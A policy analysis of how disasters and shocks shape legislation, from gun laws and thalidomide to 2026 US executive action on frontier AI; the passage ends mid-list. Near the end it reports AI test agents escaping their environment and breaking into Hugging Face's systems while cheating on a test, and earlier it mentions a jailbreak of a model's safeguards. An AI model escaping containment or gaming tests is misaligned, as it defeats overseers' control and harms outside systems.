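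Two smaller findings are also relevant to AI. Increases were more extreme than decreases in nearly every series, so governments take up a subject faster than they leave it, much as Higgs's ratchet would predict. Big shifts also happen without a change of government. Baumgartner and colleagues cite a count of the 27 largest shifts in the priorities that British governments announced in the Queen's speech. Only six of them, or 22 per cent, came in a new government's first year, which is roughly what chance would produce if a government lasts four or five years.

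Jones and colleagues went further and argued that budget changes follow a power law, a curve on which doubling the size of a change always divides its frequency by the same factor. Fatke (2019), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, tested this on 204 yearly changes in American federal spending. A power law fitted acceptably, but so did three other curves, and only about 60 of the changes were large enough to help choose between them. The four curves predict similar frequencies within the range of the data but different ones beyond it. The data are therefore a reason to expect more large changes than a bell curve predicts, but they can't be used to calculate the odds of a change bigger than any on record.

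Nor does a budget series reveal what caused a jump. For that, researchers need shocks that hit some places and spare others.

### Mass shootings and gun laws

American gun policy comes close to a natural experiment because the states write most of the rules, and when a mass shooting happens in one state, the others can serve as a comparison. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers 169 mass shootings from 1989 to 2014 and the 20,409 gun bills introduced in state legislatures from 1990 to 2014, of which 3,199 became law. It includes shootings that killed at least four people, had nothing to do with gangs, drugs or other crime, and were not mainly attacks on the killer's own family.

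Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a state's legislation after a shooting with the change over the same period in the other states. Anything that affects the whole country in a given year drops out. In simplified form, their model is:

log(expected number of bills) = state effect + year effect + state trend + β × (shooting in the previous year) + controls

The estimate of β, the effect of a mass shooting, was about 0.14. This means that a mass shooting raised the number of gun bills in that state by about 15 per cent (e^0.14 ≈ 1.15) in the following year, or 2.4 more bills in an average state. Each additional death added about 2.3 per cent. To check that the method did not produce false effects, Luca and colleagues randomly assigned imaginary shootings to states a thousand times and found no effect.

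Legislators' response was out of proportion to the number of deaths. Mass shootings accounted for about 0.13 per cent of American gun deaths, yet by a rough estimate each death in one led to as many new bills as 125 ordinary gun homicides. Attention probably explains this, since an extra hour of evening news about guns was associated with 13 per cent more bills. But deadlier shootings get more coverage, so the study can't fully separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the deaths themselves.

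To find out whether enacted laws tightened or loosened gun restrictions, Luca and colleagues hired eight people who did not know the purpose of the study and had two of them label each law from a summary. In the year after a shooting, the number of laws that loosened restrictions rose by 115 per cent under Republican-controlled legislatures, while there was no significant change in either direction under Democratic control. Across all states, shootings had no significant effect on the number of laws that tightened restrictions.

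The finding about loosening is firmer than the one about tightening. The two labellers agreed so rarely that only 37 per cent of the laws could be used, and the estimates for tightening are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Shootings that killed ten or more people led to more tightening laws under both parties, but that result is based on only 11 combinations of state and year. The design also misses reactions in other states. New York tightened its gun laws a month after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in neighbouring Connecticut in December 2012, but the study treats New York as a comparison state. Luca and colleagues looked for such spillovers into neighbouring states and found no significant ones.

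So a shock made legislators more active, and the party in power set the direction of the new laws. Both parties wanted to prevent the next shooting, but many Republicans thought that arming teachers would prevent it. After a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland in February 2018, Florida's Republican legislature tightened some gun laws and loosened others. Within a month it raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21, and a year later it allowed more teachers to carry guns.

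Organisation probably mattered too. In the years the study covers, gun-control groups had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. Poliquin told the UCLA Anderson Review that he expects gun-control advocates to have specific policies ready after future shootings, which they often lacked in the past. To predict what a disaster would do to AI law, it therefore makes sense to look first at who controls the legislature, and then at which side has already drafted a bill.

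### Seven shocks and their laws

Individual cases can show where a law came from, but not how often shocks lead to laws. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), covers the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19. This section adds four other cases to widen the range.

The American drug law of 1962 is a classic case of a scandal reviving a stalled bill. Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Its German maker withdrew it in November 1961. It had never gone on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over their prices,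 but a Senate committee had greatly weakened his bill. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story. Less than three months later, President Kennedy signed the law, which both chambers had passed unanimously.

That law still governs American medicine. Companies must prove that a drug works before they sell it, and the agency must approve it. Previously, a drug could go on sale if the agency did not object in time. The thalidomide scandal supplied the votes for these changes, which only loosely matched the problem it had exposed. Thalidomide's problem was safety, and Kelsey had blocked the drug under the old law. The requirement to prove effectiveness came from Kefauver's earlier work, and the law left out the measures against high prices that had started his campaign.

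The laws adopted after Chernobyl more closely matched the problem that the accident had exposed. No treaty obliged the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours about the 1986 explosion, and the world learned of it only after workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, governments adopted two conventions covering early warning and emergency help. Negotiators could draw on voluntary guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. Both conventions are still in force, but they deal only with what happens after an accident. Governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of reactors themselves until 1994.

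In the 2008 financial crisis, governments adopted emergency measures within weeks but took years to put lasting rules in place. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. In April 2009 the G20 governments turned an existing forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's banks. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main reform of Wall Street, in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman's collapse. The international capital rules known as Basel III, which require banks to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, followed later that year and took effect in stages over the next decade. Regulators now use a score to decide which banks are important enough to need extra capital and closer supervision.

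Many of these ideas also predated the crisis. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed a consumer agency for financial products in 2007, and Dodd-Frank created one. Most of the reforms have lasted, though Congress loosened some in 2018. It raised the threshold at which banks automatically face the strictest federal oversight from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Wilkinson and colleagues add that poorer countries, which the crisis also hurt, had little say in the new rules.

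WannaCry, a program that locks files and demands a ransom, was a more modest shock. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost the British health service £92 million and the world about $8 billion. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. A security researcher stopped the spread the evening the attack began by registering a web address that the program checked. Western governments later blamed North Korea.

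Britain responded to WannaCry by centralising how it handles cyber emergencies, with a leading role for its National Cyber Security Centre, which had opened the year before. No treaty followed. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with clarifying that states should not target hospitals and other vital services, but governments had already agreed on the relevant United Nations norms in 2015, so the attack at most provided a vivid example.

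Covid-19 was by far the deadliest of the seven, with more than 7 million recorded deaths and an estimated 19 to 36 million including unrecorded ones. International rules took far longer to change than national ones. World Health Organization (WHO) members agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty in December 2021 and adopted it in May 2025, more than five years after the emergency began. The treaty has no real means of enforcement, the United States stayed out, and governments left for later talks a central part on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the resulting vaccines.

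Most of the emergency restrictions have ended, and in some places governments now have less power than they did before the shock. More than half of US states passed laws that limit what health officials can order in a future epidemic. A shock can therefore reduce government power if enough people come to resent the emergency measures.

The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 harmed nobody, but it led Americans to conclude that Soviet rockets could soon reach their cities. In July 1958 Congress created the space agency NASA, which grew out of an aviation research agency founded in 1915. Advocates of federal money for schools had been looking for an argument for years, and that September Congress voted large sums for science education. Both superpowers also built missiles faster. Fear of a "missile gap" helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency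 in 1960, although the United States turned out to be ahead. If one country's AI developers surprised their rivals with a much better model, governments might similarly respond by removing restrictions and spending more.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best evidence that governments can agree a strong treaty without mass casualties. Industry resisted regulation for a decade after two chemists first warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer. Governments had already signed a framework convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. DuPont, the biggest producer of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits in 1986, when it expected to sell substitutes. The treaty began with a partial cut in CFCs, restricted trade with countries outside it and allowed its members to tighten the limits later, which they did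 repeatedly. They have phased out about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting chemicals compared with 1990 levels.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed what caused the ozone hole, acting on a well-supported theory and a frightening measurement. That is encouraging for people who want rules on AI before a disaster. But agreement was easier because few companies produced the chemicals, substitutes were coming, and nobody expected refrigerants to provide a military advantage.

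### Chatham House's four factors

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding international rules for AI are close to impossible at present, because the United States and China both put national advantage first and private companies know far more than any regulator. They think a crisis could change this, and they draw four factors from their case studies and expert interviews that decide whether it leads to effective rules.

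Framing is how people understand the event. If they see a shared threat rather than one company's mistake, governments can justify stronger measures. Legitimate authority means some official or body can decide quickly and others accept its right to do so. Existing pathways are the laws, forums and emergency procedures through which a decision takes effect. Aligned incentives mean enough powerful participants gain from the new rules to keep them in place once the fear has passed.

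The table applies the factors to all seven cases. The entries are rough judgements, and a historian could dispute several of them.

| Shock | Framing | Legitimate authority | Existing pathway | Incentives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | Agreed | Congress and the drug agency | A bill in the Senate | Aligned once the scandal broke | Lasting law |
| Chernobyl | Agreed | An agency that both blocs trusted | Voluntary guidelines | Largely aligned | Two narrow, lasting treaties |
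| Financial crisis | Largely agreed | Central banks and finance ministries | G20 and bank regulators | Aligned among rich countries | Broad, mostly lasting rules |
| WannaCry | Agreed | Strong in Britain, absent internationally | Only national ones | Divided | National reform, no treaty |
| Covid-19 | Contested | WHO, with little power | International health rules | Divided | Late and weak treaty |
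| Sputnik | Agreed, as a race | President and Congress | An aviation agency | Aligned at home, opposed abroad | Faster race |
| Ozone hole | Agreed | The UN's environment programme | A framework convention | Aligned | Strong, lasting treaty |

Incentives best distinguish the successes from the failures. Covid had a pathway, since the WHO and its health regulations already existed, but governments wanted vaccines for their own citizens first and blamed each other for the outbreak. WannaCry spread through a software flaw that American intelligence had found and kept for its own use until it leaked, so the major powers had reasons to avoid strict rules. This is discouraging for AI governance, because officials can build a pathway in advance but mostly cannot create the incentives.

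Sputnik scores well on every factor within the United States, and it led to an arms race. The factors help explain whether a government will act, but not whether its action will reduce the danger. The counts in the gun-law study support the same conclusion.

A more technical weakness is that the list of factors changes during the paper. By the end of the case studies, Wilkinson and colleagues explain the success of the financial reforms partly by "symmetric harm", meaning that the crisis hurt all the major economies at once. Chernobyl doesn't fit, since the fallout hit the Soviet Union and Europe much harder than the United States, yet the US government still supported the conventions. With seven cases and a flexible list, someone can nearly always find a factor that accounts for the outcome, so the factors are a good checklist but not a sound basis for prediction.

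### Preparing for an AI crisis

The four factors lead mostly to advice about preparing before a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft "off-the-shelf" agreements now, with the scope and main obligations settled and separate modules for different kinds of crisis, such as a financial crash or an AI-designed pathogen. Existing bodies would enforce the agreements where possible. The drafts would include red lines, which are levels of risk that governments have agreed in advance not to accept, and a planned response if one is crossed.

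Their other proposals cover who would act and with what tools:

- National AI safety institutes would get a formal role in emergencies, with the money to perform it, and would form joint rapid-response teams.
- Governments would write emergency powers that take effect under defined conditions, with courts and parliaments able to check them.
- Developers would build in ways to shut a model down, and would share information about failures with governments.
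- Rival governments would set up direct lines like the one between Moscow and Washington after the Cuban Missile Crisis.
- Allied governments would prepare to investigate together and name the cause publicly, and officials would rehearse in exercises.

History supports some of these proposals better than others. The nuclear guidelines of 1984 and 1985 are a strong argument for preparing drafts in advance, and the dispute over Covid's origin is a strong argument for joint investigation. Wilkinson and colleagues' own example of a ready draft is weaker. In 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate. A draft had been available for years, but it went unused until enough governments wanted it.

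Covid showed that governments may not act promptly when an alarm is raised. The WHO declared its highest level of alarm on 30 January 2020, but most Western governments waited until March to impose serious restrictions. An AI trigger would work better if it gave a named official a power to use on the day it was met, though governments are reluctant to give up control of such decisions. The seven cases provide no evidence about shutdown switches. The merits of those proposals depend on technical questions, and a switch controlled by the developer would not stop copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

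The whole programme is also circular, because if rivalry prevents agreement today, it should also prevent agreement on the core of a draft treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues answer that a draft commits nobody, so governments can discuss it calmly and leave enforcement for later. That is reasonable up to a point, and it is roughly what happened with the nuclear guidelines. But the interests of Washington and Beijing conflict most over enforcement, and a draft that omits it would leave frightened people to settle the hardest question in very little time. The parts of the programme that one country or a few allies can carry out alone, such as funding a safety institute to investigate accidents, look more worthwhile.

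### Crises that changed little

Case studies in this field can't show how often disasters lead to laws. Historians write about thalidomide because a law followed, and few people write about the disasters after which nothing happened. Suppose 20 of 25 major safety laws, or 80 per cent, each followed a different disaster. If 500 comparable disasters happened in those years, only 4 per cent of them were followed by one of these laws.

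Shocks that led to limited legal change, or none, are easy to find. The Three Mile Island accident led to stricter American rules but no treaty. The 2011 Fukushima disaster had the same official severity rating as Chernobyl, but the international response was a voluntary action plan. Germany, however, decided within months to close all its reactors. Four months after the Sandy Hook school shooting, a proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers failed in the US Senate, with 54 of the 60 votes it needed. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax, and Congress responded by making credit freezes free. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals, but no major American law followed.

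The last two probably resemble a likely AI accident more than Chernobyl does. Both were expensive, technical and confusing, and people could blame a particular company.

Hindsight also distorts the timing. Nearly everyone counts Dodd-Frank and the pandemic treaty as responses to their crises, though the first took 22 months and the second more than five years. The longer after a shock an analyst keeps counting laws, the more of them will seem to result from it, including some that would have passed anyway.

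The gun-law study avoids most of this. Luca and colleagues defined a mass shooting in advance, included every one they could find whether or not a law followed, and compared the results with those in places that had no shooting. A similar study of AI would need a fixed definition of a serious incident, a full list of such incidents and many legislatures to compare. Until such a study exists, the famous cases are most useful for showing what a successful response required, and they probably make such a response look more likely than it is.

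## Executive action on AI in 2026

In the first half of 2026, the US government went from promising to leave AI developers alone to deciding when they could release their best models. It did so under existing powers, without a new law. This is the best-documented policy breakthrough for frontier AI so far, although the government still keeps the central document secret.

### From deregulation to a draft order

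President Trump revoked President Biden's AI executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Fifteen months later, his White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The main reason was Mythos, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. It was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic shared it only with selected partners.

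The announcement was a warning that harmed nobody, more like the discovery of the ozone hole than Chernobyl, and it persuaded officials who had been committed to a hands-off approach to AI. Unlike the ozone warning, it came from a company that benefits when people think its models are powerful, which gave sceptics a reason to discount it.

By May the White House had drafted an order under which developers would give the government access to their strongest models for up to 90 days. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then cancelled it hours beforehand. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, attributes the cancellation to phone calls from David Sacks, the former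 White House AI czar, and other technology leaders. Their most prominent objection was that the order would slow American developers in the race with China. Some opponents also worried that the voluntary review could become a licensing system.

Trump signed a revised order twelve days later, on 2 June. The main change was to shorten the 90 days to 30. One critic, in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, was surprised by how little else the objectors had won. Executive orders face so little friction that a few phone calls can stop one and its supporters can revive it within two weeks.

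### The text of the June order

The order gave officials 60 days to set up a three-part review. First, the National Security Agency would help develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and its director would decide which models were dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days. Finally, the government and the developer would jointly choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get early access to the model.

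In the White House text, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, though press reports usually describe them as the period before a model's release. The public gets the model later, and the order doesn't limit how long the trusted-partner stage can last.

The test is also limited to cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not count as covered. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* still argues that the test is a stronger basis for reviewing models than anything in President Biden's order, because a mandatory system would need a way to tell when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

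The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing changed little. Just Security points out that the president could not have imposed licensing through the order anyway, because it does not rely on any statute that would allow it. The disclaimer also applies only to the section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore still use its export controls, and it did so ten days later.

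### How export-control law reached a chatbot

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, for general use. The Commerce Department's letter barring foreign nationals from both models arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit suing for records of the government's AI reviews.

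The two sides disagree about what prompted the letter, and nobody outside the dispute has enough evidence to settle it. Rozenshtein sets out both accounts. According to Sacks, a company that both Anthropic and the government trusted, reportedly Amazon, found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

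Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, so lawyers could see which provisions the department had cited. Its legal argument needed four steps:

1. The models are technology that the department may control. It cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.
2. The department may impose the control through an "is informed" letter. It cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela.
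3. Under the deemed-export rule, a release to a foreign national counts as an export.
4. Letting a foreign national use a model counts as releasing it.

The second step fits badly, because the directive applied to foreigners of every nationality and the letter identified no military-intelligence use. The fourth is probably the weakest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Fable's users send prompts and receive answers but never see the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. In 2016 the department itself said that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

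Commerce's best reply is distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese developers do this. But the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation does not seem enough to make a chatbot an export.

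Rozenshtein suggests the department could also argue that a model's answer is controlled technology if it contains information needed to build, for instance, a tool for cyberattacks. This would avoid the question of release, since the user receives the answer. But the department's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention any type of answer. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

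A control on the weights alone would have had a much stronger legal basis. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so such a control would have affected only the company's foreign employees, including some of the researchers who might have fixed the jailbreak.

These weaknesses made little practical difference in June. A wilful breach of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, and a company with ninety minutes to decide is unlikely to risk that over a point of legal interpretation. Legion LegalTech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, and the models were available again on 1 July, after a 19-day absence. As with the tariffs that the Supreme Court later struck down, the rule took full effect before any court had examined it. The episode is good evidence that existing powers allow very fast action, though it does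 little to show that such action would survive a lawsuit.

### Why critics call it licensing

The change next affected OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but had agreed to a government request. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

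Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system, which exists in practice but not in law. He argues this more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing. But the government now sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it first and tells the developer when the model can go on sale. After what happened to Anthropic, a developer that receives a "voluntary" request has good reason to think that refusing would harm its business.

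Critics on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recalls that, as soon as Trump signed the order, its writer predicted involuntary preapproval. Some opponents of the May draft had feared this too. These critics deserve some credit because a prediction is better evidence than an interpretation made afterwards.

Unlike a licensing law, the June order does not make it an offence to release a model without permission, so the government would need to find another power each time a developer refused to cooperate. Its strongest known option, export control, works best against a company that runs its models on its own servers and can't tell its users apart by nationality. It works much less well against a developer that publishes its weights, because the export rules exempt software that is already widely available. The review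 framework reportedly also excludes these open models, although they are the hardest to withdraw once somebody finds a problem.

OpenAI's reasons for complying are also uncertain. The company was already discussing its plans with the government, and it may have valued good relations with officials or shared some of their concerns. Two companies' behaviour over one summer is too little evidence to distinguish compliance out of fear from willing cooperation.

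### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework around the order's deadline at the start of August. The administration decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right have also asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reports.

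On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found, but it had to list them. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the little-known news site Bot Mutiny, summarises the list. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Twenty-eight of the other records are messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have a covered model before its release. The earliest message is from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, so the government was approving customers five weeks before it had finished the framework for approving them.

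The last record is a draft executive order from 24 May, three days after the cancelled ceremony. The government identified it as the document that covers the framework's legal authority, and withheld it partly on the basis of attorney-client privilege. The public therefore can't see the government's explanation of why it is allowed to run the system.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A published hacking test would help developers train their models to pass it, and the partner lists come from companies' confidential customer records. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments should review powerful models before release, but argues that they can keep the test secret and still publish the rules. The US did this for decades with its export controls on encryption, which specified the key lengths that required a licence while the government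 kept its methods for assessing products classified.

De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether the government will review it. The obvious measure for a public threshold is the computation used in training. An earlier federal rule set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. De Mooy would use a public threshold only to decide which models get a closer look, because computation is a poor measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computation, and later fine-tuning can greatly change what a model can do.

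De Mooy also wants written reasons, a right of appeal, published criteria for the roughly 100 organisations with early access, and automatic permission to release a model when the review period runs out. Automatic permission is the most contentious of these, because if the NSA found a serious danger on the 29th day, the government would have to invoke another legal power at once or allow the release. She would accept this because it would make officials state their legal basis. Someone who thinks a single bad release could be catastrophic might prefer that models stay unreleased until officials approve them.

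The small federal centre that tests new AI models has stopped publishing its results, so outsiders now have fewer ways to learn what the tests find. The centre has no permanent head, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this would let politicians suppress inconvenient findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

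The administration has since added a separate agreement with developers, called the AI accord. On 3 December it met representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety. They also agreed to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, including controls meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The accord goes further than the June order in one respect, because it covers how models themselves behave as well as hackers who use them. How much it adds will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and whether they publish it.

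All these arrangements depend on the goodwill of one administration. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and incoming committee chairs promise to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Necessity, grudge or bad design

Observers disagree about why the administration acted. Axios wrote before the order that AI had crossed a threshold no administration could ignore. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly treats the order and the directive as signs that governments are coming to see frontier AI as a security matter. The best evidence for this view is that the administration built a review system within four months of the Mythos announcement, even though it disliked regulation and had revoked its predecessor's order.

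But necessity explains the order better than it explains the directive. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. It had also been fighting Anthropic since February, when the Pentagon tried to dictate how the company's technology could be used. The defence secretary publicly celebrated the export controls. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* criticises the decision to single out one company on questionable evidence. It cites the security executive Katie Moussouris, who said the information the jailbreak produced was far more useful to defenders than to attackers.

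A grudge does not fully explain the controls either. The department lifted them after 18 days, and in the meantime the government asked OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon, to limit its own model. Most likely, a real worry about hacking gave officials a reason to act, and bad relations made them harsher towards Anthropic.

A third group of critics objects more to the system's design than to the motives behind it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but calls the system it created the worst version of licensing, because it is arbitrary and acts only after a release. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous models, based on third-party assessments and with protection against political favouritism. Other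 critics would have preferred no order, partly because most staff at AI companies lack the security clearance to learn how the classified test works.

Whether this system is better than none depends on what Congress would have done without it, which nobody can observe. If Congress would have passed a careful law, the improvised system did harm by making the problem look solved. If Congress would have done nothing, even a crude review might catch something.

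For the same reason, no one can estimate how the episode changed the risk of catastrophe. The controls removed two models for 19 days, which may have stopped some attacks. They also took the models away from people who were using them to repair software, and left comparable models on sale. The 30-day review might matter more in the long run, since it gives the government a chance to find a problem before the public gets the model. To judge the review, an outsider would need to know how many models the NSA had tested, what it found and what the developers changed as a result. The government has published none of this. Several years without a catastrophe would not show that the review reduces the risk either, because catastrophes are rare enough that such a period would be likely with or without it.

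### Fast moves in Asia

India tried something close to licensing two years earlier. On 1 March 2024 its technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The advisory came a week after ministers reacted angrily when Google's chatbot Gemini answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Start-ups and investors protested, and within days a minister said the advisory was meant for large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that no longer required permission but still asked platforms to label unreliable models.

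In both the Indian and American cases, officials reacted to a specific incident with a measure far broader than the problem, without consulting the companies that would have to comply. The Indian advisory had a much weaker legal basis, since lawyers doubted that the ministry could demand permission at all. It also ended sooner, although it applied to a whole industry and the American measure applied to a single company.

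China chose a slower method when its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to the news site AsiaOne, the draft covers companies that install restricted models on computers abroad, but not foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface. The American directive had targeted that kind of use. The draft also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and future open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

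Unlike most drafts, this one has an effect before it becomes final. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. The ministry therefore gets information about the industry immediately, while companies still have time to object to the permanent rules. Combining early registration with time for objections is worth copying, whether or not the controls themselves are good policy.

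The United States and China also agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and to create a channel for handling incidents. The channel resembles the direct lines between rivals that Wilkinson and colleagues recommended, and it could be valuable if an AI system caused damage in one country that looked like an attack by the other. But neither the dialogue nor the channel restricts what developers can build. The previous attempt is also a reason for caution, since the two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but held no second round before President Biden left office.

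The table rates the five measures by speed, size, legal force and durability.

| Measure | Speed | Size | Legal force | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, June 2026 | Eight weeks from the Mythos announcement to signature | Moderate: a review stage for the strongest models | None on paper, some in practice | Still in force after six months, but any president can revoke it |
| US export-control directive | Ninety minutes | Very large for one company | High | 18 days |
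| India's advisory | Immediate | Large on paper | Doubtful | Two weeks |
| China's draft controls | Registration at once, the rest later | Potentially large | High once final | Probably long, if adopted |
| US–China dialogue and channel | Fast for diplomacy, with nothing to ratify | Small | None | Unknown |

The two measures with the heaviest requirements and the shortest notice were also the first to end. With so few cases this could be chance, but a plausible explanation is that officials who act within hours have no time to find out whom a rule will affect, so they learn what problems it causes only when companies and their customers complain. The June order drew fewer such complaints because it required nothing of anyone, and it has lasted long enough for companies to build their release plans around it.

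## AI incidents, Congress and the 2026 US election

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a test. Nine days later Anthropic reported that its models had escaped test environments and entered other systems three times, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*.

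The breach nearly meets Birkland's strict definition of a focusing event. It was sudden, it hurt an identifiable company, and most officials seem to have learned of it when the public did. It also came three months before a national election, when politicians are unusually sensitive to voters' worries. The second half of 2026 is therefore a reasonable first test of whether an AI incident can lead to a federal statute.

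### From the breach to the hearing

Members of Congress introduced the first bills within two days. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

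The bill might not have applied to the breach that its sponsors cited. It covers systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports.

The FRONTIER Act, a longer bill on the safety of frontier models, was introduced on the same day. Its main sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, had published a first draft on 4 June, so the breach can't be why they wrote it, but it did give them a new argument. In a press release from Trahan's office, the Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited that week's escape as the kind of incident that should not be kept secret. This fits Kingdon's account, in which advocates finish a proposal and then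 wait for a problem to attach it to.

Pressure on Congress came from several directions over the next two months:

- On 31 July dozens of public interest groups and academics asked Congress to investigate the breach.
- On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused the company and its rivals of putting competition before safety.
- On 9 September Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI with 16 questions. He called the company "reckless" for continuing its tests after it had noticed the agents misbehaving.
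- That same week Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, with Greg Casar as its sponsor in the House.
- On 16 September 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards.

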